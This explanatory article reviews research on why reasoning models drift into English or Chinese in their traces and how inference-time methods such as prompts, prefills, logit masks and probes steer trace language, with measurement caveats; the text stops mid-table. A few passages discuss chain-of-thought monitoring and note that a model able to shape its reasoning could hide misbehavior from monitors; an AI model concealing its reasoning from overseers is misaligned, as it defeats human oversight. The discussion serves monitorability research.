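# Controlling the language of LLM reasoning at inference time, and why this does not change the model

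## Why reasoning models drift into English or Chinese, and where one can intervene

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out intermediate steps, called the reasoning trace, before it gives a final answer. The trace can run to thousands of words, and many open models (those whose weights anyone can download) separate it from the answer with a pair of markers. Well-known examples are DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and QwQ-32B and the Qwen3 family, from Alibaba. These models accept questions in many languages and mostly reply in the language of the question, but their traces are often in English or Chinese. Someone who wants the trace in a particular language, the target language, can either retrain the model or leave it unchanged and intervene while it runs. What such an intervention can achieve depends on how the model produces text.

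### How a trace comes about

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it takes in the context, meaning everything written so far: the instructions, the question and whatever part of the trace already exists. The context passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers for every token, the hidden activations. From the activations at the last position the model computes one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

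p_θ(v | context) = exp(z_v) / Σ_w exp(z_w)

Here v is a candidate for the next token, z_v is its logit, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Training fixes the weights θ, which determine the logits for each context. The program draws one token according to these probabilities or, under greedy decoding, takes the most probable one. It then appends the token to the context and repeats the process.

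Suppose a model is partway through a Chinese problem and only two tokens could open the next sentence: the Chinese word for "so", with a logit of 1, and the English word "So", with a logit of 2. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 27% and 73%. The language of a trace results from many such draws, not from an explicit setting. Each sampled token joins the context for the next, so an English sentence makes further English more likely. If each sentence carried a 2% risk of a permanent switch, only about 13% of traces would still be in the original language after a hundred sentences. Real models also switch back, but a long trace still has more chances to drift than a short answer.

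The answer comes out of the same loop, with the trace now part of its context:

p_θ(trace, answer | question) = p_θ(trace | question) × p_θ(answer | question, trace)

Because the answer depends on the trace as written, a change in the trace's language can change whether the answer is right.

### The default to hub languages

In *Language Matters*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran language detection on the reasoning traces and answers of several open models. They called the languages the traces defaulted to, mainly English and Chinese, "reasoning hubs". Larger models such as QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B reasoned in English about questions in many languages but answered in the language of the question, so the trace and answer were in different languages in over 90% of cases. Across the models, questions in Swahili and Telugu consistently led to English traces, while questions in Japanese and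 Korean led to traces in the same language or in a larger one such as Chinese.

Ordinary chat models have this problem far less. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) cites measurements across 18 languages in which general-purpose models kept to the input language more than 95% of the time. Reasoning models scored much lower, and lowest in their traces. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) found that newer models still wrote their traces almost entirely in English, even though they mostly answered in the target language.

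Which hub a model switches to is harder to predict. In *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, Lin and Jurgens (2026) collected about 14,000 traces from 17 models on prompts in 23 languages. English dominated the mixed traces for most prompt languages, but Chinese tended to dominate them for Arabic, Hindi and Thai prompts. Chinese is related to none of these three languages, so the results do not fit Tam and colleagues' idea that models move to a larger language related to the user's own. Models can also fall back on languages other than English and Chinese. *mmPISA-bench* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude did parts of its reasoning in Russian on Kazakh prompts. The researchers noticed only because one of them reads both languages, and they suspect that similar cases elsewhere go unseen.

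### Where the habit comes from

Models drift into English partly because training data for reasoning is most abundant in English, as Jinnai (2026) points out in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*. But the habit is not fully formed after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text. *GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava et al., 2026) measured how often various models reasoned in the language of the prompt before any further training. Qwen3-4B-Base, which has only been pretrained, did so on about half of Chinese and Japanese prompts. In most of the finished Qwen3 models, Chinese was the only language besides English to account for at least 2.5% of reasoning traces, so something after pretraining had removed the others.

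In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which training stage was responsible. They compared models from two families on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems, and counted code-switches, the points where a trace passes from one language to another, ignoring formulas. After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on written example responses and then on human preferences between responses. Reasoning models go through a further stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program rewards the model when its final answer is correct. The table gives Li and colleagues' results for Chinese prompts.

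| Model | Latest kind of training | Problems with a switch | Switches per problem | Tokens not in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining | 14.8% | 1.98 | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Examples and preferences | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Verifiable rewards | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | Verifiable rewards | 29.2% | 6.20 | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Examples and preferences | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% |
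| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Verifiable rewards | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Verifiable rewards | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |

Li and colleagues suggest that training on human-written examples and human preferences suppresses language mixing, because the examples are mostly in one language and raters prefer responses in one language. They suggest that mixing returns with verifiable rewards because these put no constraint on the trace. Longer traces do not account for the jump from 8.8% to 77.4%, since QwQ-32B-Preview switched languages about once every 217 tokens, compared with about once every 1,987 for the Instruct model.

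The comparison is weaker than it looks, though, and Li and colleagues call their conclusion preliminary. The reasoning models went through other stages besides reinforcement learning, so nobody can attribute the whole difference to any one stage. R1-Zero also switched less than R1 in these tests, even though DeepSeek had reported mixing in R1-Zero and trained R1 with an extra reward for keeping to one language. Li and colleagues suggest that greedy decoding may be the reason. That is plausible, since greedy decoding never picks a word with a 27% chance when a rival has 73%, but it would also mean that the table understates some of the mixing that users see under ordinary sampling. Even QwQ-32B-Preview wrote over 95% of its tokens in Chinese (last column), and most of the switches are brief, such as an English technical term or a "wait" in a Chinese sentence. Chinese is also a hub language,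 so the table is little evidence of what happens when a Thai or Swahili speaker gets a whole trace in English.

Following a single model through reinforcement learning avoids the problem of confounded stages. Li and colleagues examined checkpoints from one such run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The share of responses containing a language switch rose from 25% at the start to 100% by step 1,800. In the early checkpoints, mixed-language responses scored higher than monolingual ones (0.524 against 0.386 at step 400), but by step 1,200 monolingual responses scored higher. The percentages are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests a small sample.

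*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) gives firmer evidence, and for whole traces. Its experiments use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common algorithm for this kind of training. For each question the model writes a group of responses, and a checker gives each one a reward r. The algorithm compares that reward with the group's average, and this difference, often rescaled, is the response's advantage:

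advantage of response i = r_i − average of r over the group

Training then adjusts θ to make the tokens of responses with a positive advantage more probable. Suppose a model with weak Ukrainian gets a Ukrainian problem, and a few of its responses slip into English. If those responses are correct more often than the rest, their English tokens become more probable, even if the reward does not favor English itself. The next group then contains more English, and the cycle repeats.

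That is what happened when the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, on school arithmetic problems translated into Ukrainian. Between roughly steps 100 and 250, Ukrainian words fell from 82.9% of its output to 0.3%, while accuracy rose by 17.1 points to 70.9%. The drift depended on the language, the model and the difficulty of the problems. Llama and Qwen-2.5-1.5B both kept using Chinese and Japanese almost throughout. Llama also kept using Thai, but Qwen's use of it collapsed. After 2,000 steps on Korean school arithmetic, Qwen's output on that material was still 94% Korean. With harder problems in the training mix, the figure was 14.5%, and accuracy on the Korean version of MATH500 went from 27.1% to 46.7%. The language switch may not explain all of that gain, because the training data changed too.

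Many smaller reasoning models never go through this process. Their developers instead distil them by fine-tuning an existing model on traces written by a stronger one. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) compares three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 with the models they started from, on logic puzzles in six languages. Wang and colleagues identified the language of each line and computed the entropy of the languages' shares, which is zero when every line is in the same language and grows as the shares become more even. Average entropy rose in all three pairs, from 0.10 to 0.18, from 0.17 to 0.26 and from 0.07 to 0.23. It fell for a few individual languages, such as Chinese in the 32-billion-parameter pair. Wang and colleagues suspect that the distillation data were mostly English and Chinese, but DeepSeek has not published the data's composition.

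Wang and colleagues also explain why the answer usually stays in the user's language when the trace does not. Developers check and reward the answer, while the trace can take any form that leads to it. The language preference may not be limited to the written text, since they also found a lean towards Latin script in the models' hidden activations.

### Readable traces and correct answers

People want to control the language of a trace for two reasons, and the reasons can call for opposite choices.

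One reason to control the language of a reasoning trace is so that people can read it. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a trace is useful for oversight only if it is in a language the user knows, and *MET* (2026), a study of moral reasoning across languages, makes the same case for auditing. AI safety researchers also want readable traces, because a monitor that reads them may catch a model planning something harmful. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, rates the legibility of a trace from 0 to 4 and gives 0 to a trace in a different language from the prompt. The same trace can still get full marks for coverage, which measures whether all the necessary reasoning is present once the trace is translated. Translation can therefore help an overseer who has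 the tools and the time, but not a user who wants to follow along unaided. The paper also distinguishes legibility from faithfulness, which is whether the trace reflects what the model actually computed, and a trace in perfect Bengali can be unfaithful as easily as one in English.

The other reason models drift is that they tend to solve problems more accurately in English or Chinese. In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, Shafique and Marchisio (2026) tested models on mathematics at four levels of difficulty and instructed them to reason in the language of the question. At the lowest level, a distilled 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote 97.9% of its traces for Bengali problems in Bengali. At the next level, it wrote only 1.6% in Bengali, yet its accuracy rose from 47.5% to 50.9%. For Swahili problems, the share of traces in Swahili fell from 89.9% to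 1.9%, and accuracy rose from 4.5% to 35.7%. The two levels contain different problems, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it is hard to see what else would explain higher accuracy on harder problems.

The size of the conflict varies widely. When Tam and colleagues steered traces into the language of the question instead of English, accuracy on mathematics fell by about 2 points for Chinese and by more than 31 for Swahili. On questions about culture, reasoning in the local language sometimes helped. Dobler and colleagues found average gaps of only 1.3 to 4.1 points in models with sustained training in the language, which suggests that much of the penalty comes from lack of training. Anyone using the methods below on an off-the-shelf model may still have to choose, as a Swahili speaker does, between a trace they can check and an answer that is more likely to be right. A user who cares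 only about correct answers may want to push the trace towards English.

### Where one can intervene

The model computes the probability of the next token as p_θ(y_{t+1} | q, y_1 … y_t), where q is the instructions and question, and y_1 … y_t is the trace so far. One can intervene on each part of this expression to control the language of the trace.

The simplest place to intervene is the prompt, q. A user or developer adds an instruction to reason in, say, French, and the model computes its probabilities from a different context. A stronger method, called a prefill, is to write the first words of the trace, y_1 … y_k, in the target language and let the model continue. It relies on text tending to stay in the language it started in. Both methods change only what the model reads, and the model can still drift into another language later.

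Masking acts later, on the logits. Before softmax, the program sets z_v to minus infinity for every token in an unwanted script, so that exp(z_v) is zero and the token cannot appear. In the example above, masking Latin letters would raise the probability of the Chinese word for "so" from 27% to 100%. Wang and colleagues used this method to restrict traces to chosen scripts. A fixed mask blocks every switch into an unwanted script, including ones that would have helped. Li and colleagues therefore trained a probe, a small separate classifier that uses the hidden activations at a possible switch to predict whether switching would help or harm. The program then blocks or forces the switch accordingly. The probe's weights are not part of θ.

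Lin and Jurgens, who fine-tune models instead, regard these inference-time methods as possible complements to training. These methods leave the weights θ unchanged, so once the instruction, prefill, mask or probe is removed, the same context gives the same probabilities as before. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning replace θ with new weights θ′, which can change the probabilities for every context, including a question with no instruction about language.

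## Setting the target and measuring whether it is met

A trace can pass one language test and fail another, so anyone comparing these interventions first has to decide what the trace should look like and how to check it.

### What counts as the target language

The trace and the answer need separate targets. A Thai student may want both in Thai, while a developer in Tokyo debugging an English-language product may want Japanese traces and English answers. *PolyMath* (2025), a multilingual mathematics benchmark, scores the language of each separately, and Shafique and Marchisio use its scripts to do the same. Letting a model reason in any language does not guarantee that it will answer in the target language. Shafique and Marchisio gave a distilled 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 this freedom and asked only that it answer in the target language. In six of eight languages, fewer than 90% of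 its answers to the hardest problems complied.

A second choice is whether to target a language or a script, meaning a writing system such as Latin or Han (Chinese characters). Scripts are easy to check because each has its own ranges of character numbers in the Unicode standard. But a check for Latin script would accept an English trace for a French reader. Japanese is also hard to identify by script because it combines Chinese characters with two scripts of its own, hiragana and katakana. Jinnai could not reliably tell Japanese from Chinese token by token, so compared English with non-English tokens when looking inside the model.

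Li and colleagues exclude text that belongs to no particular language. Before looking for switches, they strip out formulas, digits, brackets, operators and Greek letters. They also ignore function names such as "sin", single letters, and runs of two or three capitals, which usually name points in a figure. Without these rules, almost every Chinese geometry solution would seem to switch into English. However, the rule about capitals also hides real English abbreviations such as "LCM".

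Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, removed prompts that called for code or equations, so their scores are a poor guide to mathematical traces. They also tried not to penalize borrowings that native speakers use, such as "AI" in a Japanese sentence. Whether "Cauchy-Schwarz" in a Chinese trace counts as a failure depends on who will read the trace. Whoever compares methods should decide how to score such terms before seeing any results, and apply the same rule to every method.

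### Four kinds of detector

The simplest detectors give each trace one label. The matching rate is then the share of traces whose label is the target language:

matching rate = (number of traces labeled as the target language) / (number of traces)

Qi and colleagues compute it with langdetect, a free Python package. According to its PyPI page, results on short or ambiguous text can vary between runs unless the user fixes a random seed. For the three-word phrase "Otec matka syn", langdetect gives probabilities of 57% for Slovak, 29% for Polish and 13% for Czech. Reasoning traces are much longer, but langdetect probably still misclassifies some of the text. When Qi and colleagues asked a distilled 32-billion-parameter model to reason in Chinese about competition problems, langdetect classified between 3% and 11% of the output, depending on the language of the question, as something other than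 Chinese or English. The model defaults to those two languages and is unlikely to have used a third so often.

Other papers measure language matching differently. *Beyond Input Understanding* (2026) counts a trace as consistent only if the detector returns only the requested language. *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) uses a different package, lingua, to check both traces and answers. Matching rates from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable.

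A finer method is to label the language of each line, as Wang and colleagues do with fastText. Its model recognizes 176 languages and, according to fastText's *Language identification* page, was trained on Wikipedia and two other text collections, which don't much resemble partly worked algebra. Wang and colleagues mark a line as "unknown" if the detector's confidence is below 0.5. These lines mostly consist of symbols or mix several languages, so the cutoff removes some of the language mixing the method is meant to find.

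Marchisio and colleagues turn line labels into a stricter score, the line-level pass rate, which counts a response as correct only if every line is in the right language. This suited their experiments, in which responses had at most 100 tokens. But a detector that mislabels 1% of lines at random would fail about 63% of 100-line traces written entirely in the target language. The share of lines in the target language is a steadier measure for long traces.

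Li and colleagues classify characters in the main Chinese range as Chinese and runs of unaccented Latin letters as English, and record a switch wherever the text changes from one to the other. They report the number of switches, the average number of tokens between them and the fraction of tokens outside the prompt's language. The number of switches and the fraction can rank traces in opposite orders. For a Chinese prompt, a trace that moves to English after one sentence and stays there has one switch but is almost wholly English, while a trace with ten borrowed English terms can have twenty switches and still be 99% Chinese. The rule works only for this pair of languages, since it would classify most French words as English.

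Jinnai's test for Japanese is the most lenient because a trace needs only one hiragana character to count. Chinese does not use hiragana, so purely Chinese traces fail, but an English trace can pass by quoting a few words of a Japanese question. Jinnai checked that the traces of the model trained to reason in Japanese were in Japanese throughout. The figures for the untrained comparison models on Japanese questions are less certain and may be too high.

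The following invented trace shows how much the measures' results can differ. The target language is Japanese, and the problem is to count the multiples of 12 up to 100.

> まず、100以下の12の倍数を数えます。 (Japanese: "First, I count the multiples of 12 up to 100.")
>
> 我们可以用100除以12,得到8余4。 (Chinese: "We can divide 100 by 12, which gives 8 remainder 4.")
>
> Wait, let me check that 8 × 12 = 96 is below 100.
>
> 96小于100,而108大于100。 (Chinese: "96 is less than 100, and 108 is greater than 100.")
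>
> So the answer should be 8.

| Measure | Result | Is the trace in Japanese? |
|---|---|---|
| At least one hiragana character | Found in the first line | Yes |
| One label for the whole trace | Probably English, which has the most letters | No |
| Every line must match | One line in five matches | No |
| Share of lines | 20% Japanese, 40% Chinese, 40% English | One-fifth |
| Chinese–English switch count | 3 switches | Cannot tell |

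A reader of all three languages would count four switches. Li and colleagues' rule counts three because it ignores hiragana and classifies the Chinese characters in the first line as Chinese, so it misses the switch from Japanese to Chinese. For a Japanese reader who wants to follow the reasoning, the share of lines is the most useful measure here.

### Language-mixing entropy

The entropy that Wang and colleagues compute from their line labels is:

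H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

Here p_k is the share of language k, and the sum runs over all the languages found. Their example is a distribution of 50% English, 20% French and 30% Chinese. With natural logarithms, for which the unit is the nat, the calculation is:

H = 0.5 × 0.693 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.3 × 1.204 ≈ 0.347 + 0.322 + 0.361 ≈ 1.03 nats

The maximum entropy for three languages is ln 3, or about 1.10, which occurs when they have equal shares. The invented trace has an entropy of 1.05. However, a detector might well label its fourth line "unknown" because it is mostly digits. The entropy would then be 1.04 if the analyst dropped the line and 1.33 if "unknown" counted as a fourth language.

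Entropy measures how mixed the text is, regardless of which languages it contains. If a French user gets every trace in English, the entropy is zero, just as it would be if every trace were in French. Wang and colleagues also average the language shares over a whole dataset before computing the entropy. If half the traces were purely English and half purely French, this method would give ln 2, or 0.69, even though no trace mixed languages. Averaging the entropies of individual traces would give zero. Reporting both figures, along with the share of the target language, would remove the ambiguity.

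Entropy has an advantage over pass rates, under which one stray line counts as the same failure as a reply entirely in the wrong language. *Large Language Models are Easily Confused* (2024) applies a related measure, language confusion entropy, to Marchisio and colleagues' benchmark and compares the results with the benchmark's pass rates.

### What to report with the matching rate

The matching rate alone is misleading, because a model asked to reason in Swahili could score perfectly by writing fluent nonsense in Swahili. Accuracy alone is also misleading, because it can rise when a model abandons the target language, as Shafique and Marchisio found. *Beyond Input Understanding* sensibly reports the two separately and does not mark an answer wrong because of the language of its trace. However, the two averages do not determine how often a matching trace and a correct answer occur together.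 If 80% of traces match and 50% of answers are correct, both could hold for anywhere from 30% to 50% of problems. A user who needs both therefore needs that joint figure as well.

The report should include the language of the answer, because an intervention on the trace can change that too. It should also include trace length, because the same reasoning can take more tokens in one language than in another, which uses more compute and raises the risk of hitting the token limit. Shafique and Marchisio doubled the usual limit of 32,768 tokens for this reason. Which language takes more tokens can vary with the problems. In Li and colleagues' tests, QwQ-32B-Preview averaged about 11,100 tokens on Chinese versions of problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and 6,700 on the English versions. On problems from the Chinese college entrance examination, the English versions took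 more tokens, about 2,500 against 1,500. Jinnai's default limit of 4,096 tokens would cut off many traces of the length seen on AIME.

Some traces never reach an answer because they hit the length limit or get stuck repeating themselves. Wang and colleagues exclude such traces from their analysis of mixing, which is reasonable when they are rare and unrelated to language. Excluding them is risky when comparing interventions, because forcing a model to reason in a language it handles poorly could itself cause the loops. Suppose 20 of 100 traces never finish and 60 of the other 80 end in a correct answer. Accuracy is then 75% among finished traces but 60% overall. The unfinished traces account for the difference, and users experience the lower figure.

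### Noise on small benchmarks

Many of the accuracy figures in this field come from AIME, which has 30 problems per yearly set, so one more correct answer raises accuracy by 1/30, or 3.3 percentage points. When Li and colleagues let a probe control language switches, their largest gain on AIME 2024 was one problem.

Under ordinary sampling, a model can easily solve a problem on one run and miss it on another by chance. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models with 20 random seeds each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds, with the largest on the smallest benchmarks. They recommend averaging at least ten runs. In the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), repeated runs of a distilled 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 scored anywhere from 30% to 70% on AIME 2025. *One Symptom, Three Levers*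 (2026) concludes that a three-point gain from a single run is usually noise, and recommends averaging over several seeds and reporting a confidence interval.

Greedy decoding removes random draws but not other sources of variation. Hochlehnert and colleagues saw accuracy on AIME 2024 move by up to 8 points when they ran the same model on different computing clusters. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, moved accuracy by up to 15 points. Runs with and without an intervention should therefore use the same machine and settings.

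Running more seeds also cannot make up for having few problems. If a model's true accuracy is 40%, the standard error for 30 independent problems is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 30), or about 9 percentage points. Translating the problems into ten more languages adds less information than adding the same number of new problems would, because a problem that is hard in French is probably hard in Thai too. Comparing each problem's results with and without the intervention helps more, because each problem then serves as its own control.

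Memorization can also bias the comparison. *One Symptom, Three Levers* reports that some models can complete half of the AIME 2024 problem statements from memory. If they memorized the English versions, English traces may have an advantage that has little to do with reasoning.

### The removal test

Even a reliable rise in the matching rate does not reveal whether the model itself has changed. To find out, one can take the intervention away and measure again:

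1. Choose prompts that do not mention any language, and write most of them in a language other than the target. Run the original model on them and record the matching rate, accuracy and trace length.
2. Turn on the intervention and run the same prompts.
3. Turn it off by deleting the instruction or prefill, lifting the mask or disconnecting the probe. Start a new conversation for each prompt and run them all again.
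4. Compare the third set of results with the first.

If the model is unchanged, results from the first and third runs should differ no more than results from different seeds do. Under greedy decoding, with the same software and hardware, the outputs should normally match token for token. The runs use new conversations because a Japanese trace left in the context would act like a prefill and encourage more Japanese.

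A retrained model has no separate intervention to remove, so the test is to run it on the neutral prompts and compare its output with the original model's. Jinnai did this for Japanese, using coding, mathematics and science tasks with English instructions. Every trace from the retrained model contained hiragana.

The same study shows why the prompts have to be neutral. In an earlier attempt that failed, 6 of 192 traces contained Japanese, all on tasks that called for Japanese output. The language of the prompt also affects the language of the trace. The model that Jinnai started from used hiragana in 73% of its traces on the Japanese version of a science benchmark and in none on the English version. A researcher who ran a removal test for Japanese with only Japanese prompts could therefore mistake this existing tendency for a lasting effect of the intervention.

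## Asking for a language in the prompt

Anyone can ask a model to reason in a particular language, even when using a commercial chatbot whose provider gives no access to the start of the trace or to the logits. But asking is the least reliable of the four methods, and its success varies widely with the language, the model and the problem.

### Wording and position

Qi and colleagues put the request before the problem and write it in the target language. The English version begins "Please always think in English." *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same sentence, such as "Bitte denken Sie immer auf Deutsch" for German. Shafique and Marchisio put theirs after the question and ask for the answer in that language too: "Use English to think and answer." In *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the request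 is in English, names the language and adds that "no other language is allowed". *Building Multilingual Bridges*, by researchers at Cohere, uses "Think in the same language as the prompt," which names no language and so would suit a service with users in many countries.

Writing the request in the target language may help, since it puts more text in that language into the context. But these studies differ in their models and problems as well as their wording, so their results do not show which wording works best.

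The request can go in the user's message, where Cohere's researchers put it, or in the system message, a block of standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation. The developer of a Thai tutoring app would use the system message so that students don't have to repeat the request. Both messages are part of the context from which the model calculates the next token, although training can teach it to give one more weight than the other. None of these experiments compares the two positions.

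### Why a request is easy to override

A request shifts the model's probabilities but does not force the trace to begin in the requested language. Suppose a trace could open with either the English "Okay", with a logit of 6, or the French "Bon", with a logit of 0. The French opening has a probability of about 0.25%. If a request to think in French raises its logit to 5, the odds of a French opening grow by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, but its probability is still only 27%. Under greedy decoding, which Qi and colleagues used, the trace would still open in English every time, and the matching rate would be zero.

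An English opening then favors more English, while the request stays the same length. Published examples show models using the wrong language from the start. In one from Qi and colleagues, a model received a geometry problem in Japanese and a request to think in Japanese, but its trace opened with the Chinese word for "okay". In one from Shafique and Marchisio, the question was in Arabic and the trace began "Okay, let's see." These two examples look more like a wrong first choice than a gradual drift, but they cannot show how often this happens.

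### Which requests succeed

Qi and colleagues tested six open models on 370 questions, each in 11 languages. The questions came from AIME, GPQA (graduate-level multiple-choice science) and MGSM (school arithmetic). The table shows how often the trace was in the requested language.

| Model | AIME | GPQA | MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 49.0% | 33.1% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 48.5% | 44.4% | 79.3% |
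| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 40.9% | 42.8% | 83.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 46.3% | 42.3% | 94.0% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 27.6% | 23.7% | 72.8% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 32.9% | 32.8% | 83.1% |

Among the distilled DeepSeek models, the larger ones complied far more often on school arithmetic but no more often on AIME.

The 46.3% average for the 32-billion-parameter model covers all 121 combinations of question language and requested language, including unlikely ones such as a Telugu question with a request to think in Swahili. Most users would ask for the language of their own question, and the average for those 11 combinations is about two-thirds. Both averages include requests for English and Chinese, which the model would often have used anyway.

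The differences between languages are much larger than this. The next table gives the 32-billion-parameter model's results for selected languages. The last column comes from Zhao and colleagues, who tested the same model on general-knowledge questions in 15 languages and measured the share of sentences, rather than whole traces, in the requested language.

| Requested language | AIME, question in the same language | AIME, average over 11 question languages | General knowledge, question in the same language |
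|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 100% | 96% | Not tested |
| Chinese | 91% | 92% | 88% |
| Bengali | 98% | 53% | 17% |
| German | 96% | 40% | 87% |
| Thai | 42% | 22% | Not tested |
| Swahili | 25% | 3% | 40% |
| Japanese | 9% | 5% | 37% |
| French | 3% | 4% | 5% |

Requests for French mostly produced reasoning in English. English accounted for at least 96% of the traces on AIME questions in ten of the 11 languages, and 70% on those in Swahili. Requests for Japanese mostly produced Chinese. Qi and colleagues asked native speakers to check those traces in case the detector had confused the two languages, and the speakers confirmed that the traces were in Chinese. Requests for Russian produced Russian at least 80% of the time, whatever the language of the question.

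Qi and colleagues point to the training data, which may explain which languages the model falls back on. It doesn't explain which requests the model ignores, since French text is far more plentiful online than Bengali. A shared script may be part of the reason. French and Swahili use the same letters as English, and Japanese shares many characters with Chinese, so a trace in these languages has more tokens at which it could slip into a hub language. But German also uses Latin letters, and the model almost always kept to it on German questions. Qi and colleagues translated their requests with GPT-4o mini, and poor translation could also weaken a request, but that is an unlikely explanation for French.

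The Bengali row shows that one experiment's result can be a poor guide to another's. The same model, given much the same request, reasoned in Bengali on 98% of Bengali competition problems but wrote only 17% of its sentences in Bengali on general-knowledge questions. The different detectors and units could explain some of the gap, but hardly all of it. A developer who needs Bengali traces would have to test the request on questions from their own app.

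Zhao and colleagues tested eight models, and the larger ones did not comply more often. Averaged over the 15 languages, compliance was about 69% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-based distillation of DeepSeek-R1 and 40% for the 32-billion-parameter one. For the two distillations based on Meta's Llama, it was 43% at 8 billion parameters and 24% at 70 billion. The two Qwen3 models wrote well over half of their sentences in the requested language when it was English, Chinese or Arabic, but no more than 7% when it was any of the other 12.

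If a model ignores a request to reason in French and reasons in English, its accuracy score measures how well it reasons in English. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-32B answered 68% of the French questions correctly when asked to reason in French, but only about 1% of the sentences in its traces were French.

### Unwilling or unable?

A model might ignore a request to reason in a particular language because it gives the request too little weight, or because it cannot reason at length in that language. *Building Multilingual Bridges* argues for the second explanation, because models follow language requests much better in their answers than in their reasoning traces. If this is right, a request can only make a model more likely to use an ability it already has.

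The argument does not hold for every language. When given a prefill instead of just a request, Qi and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model kept to the requested language in 98% of its AIME traces, so it could evidently write long traces in French and Japanese. It also solved fewer problems with the prefill, which suggests that it reasons less well in many of these languages. Training that rewarded only correct answers could have taught it to avoid them, and a one-sentence request may be too weak to overcome that.

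Models also follow other kinds of instructions less often in their traces than in their answers. Kwon and colleagues gave six open models 300 questions, each with one of six kinds of instruction, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. On average, the models followed instructions about the trace 15.6% of the time and instructions about the answer 57.3% of the time. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026) reports the same general pattern and finds that compliance falls further as problems get harder. The paper presents this as cautiously good news for safety, since a model that cannot shape its reasoning on request may also be unable to hide misbehavior there.

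Reasoning in a requested language was one of the easier instructions to follow in Kwon and colleagues' tests. All six models scored above 27% on it, while none ever reasoned in capital letters or in JSON. But the researchers chose the language at random from seven, including English and Chinese. A model that complied only for those two would score about 29% on average, so the lowest scores are weak evidence of any control.

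DeepSeek-R1 complied every time in Kwon and colleagues' test, which is hard to reconcile with Qi and colleagues' finding that the full 671-billion-parameter R1 also tends to think in English when asked for French. Kwon and colleagues used stricter wording and included easier questions, both of which may have helped. Their sample was also small. With 300 questions and six kinds of instruction, about 50 questions would have come with a language instruction, and only about seven of those would have specified French.

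### Harder problems

The collapses in Bengali and Swahili described earlier come from Shafique and Marchisio's tests on *PolyMath*, whose four levels run from school mathematics to the hardest olympiad problems. They ran each test with three seeds. The same distilled 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 wrote 99.2% of its traces in Telugu when asked to at the lowest level, but only 11.7% at the next. The share for Russian declined slowly, from 97.1% at the lowest level to 86.7% at the highest.

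Shafique and Marchisio call a fall of at least 30 percentage points between neighboring levels a breakdown. The model had breakdowns in five of the eight languages, and in four even with a threshold of 70 points. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking had none, but only because its compliance was already so low. Its matching rate for Arabic was 0% at all four levels. OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had none either. Across all levels, it wrote 99.4% of its traces for Russian questions in Russian, but only 0.4% of those for French questions in French. Counting breakdowns therefore makes the least compliant models look stable, so the matching rates are more informative.

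Qi and colleagues found a similar drop with the same 7-billion-parameter model. When they asked for Telugu, 94.6% of its traces on school arithmetic were in Telugu, compared with 15.8% on AIME, averaged over all question languages. The two teams used different prompt wordings, detectors and problem sets but found nearly the same drop, so it is unlikely to be an artifact of one setup.

The cause is less certain. A longer trace gives the model more chances to drift into another language, but that would not explain traces that are in the wrong language from the first word. Hard problems may also look more like the English and Chinese material on which the model learned long reasoning, which would make it more likely to start in one of those languages. Neither study separates the two explanations.

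Shafique and Marchisio ran a control on two models, asking for a language only in the answer. This helps to show how much the request itself mattered. The table compares the control with the main tests.

| Model | Request covers | Average accuracy | Languages with under 90% of traces matching, hardest level | Languages with under 90% of answers matching, hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Trace and answer | 36.5% | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
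| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Answer only | 35.3% | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | Trace and answer | 32.5% | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | Answer only | 32.4% | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

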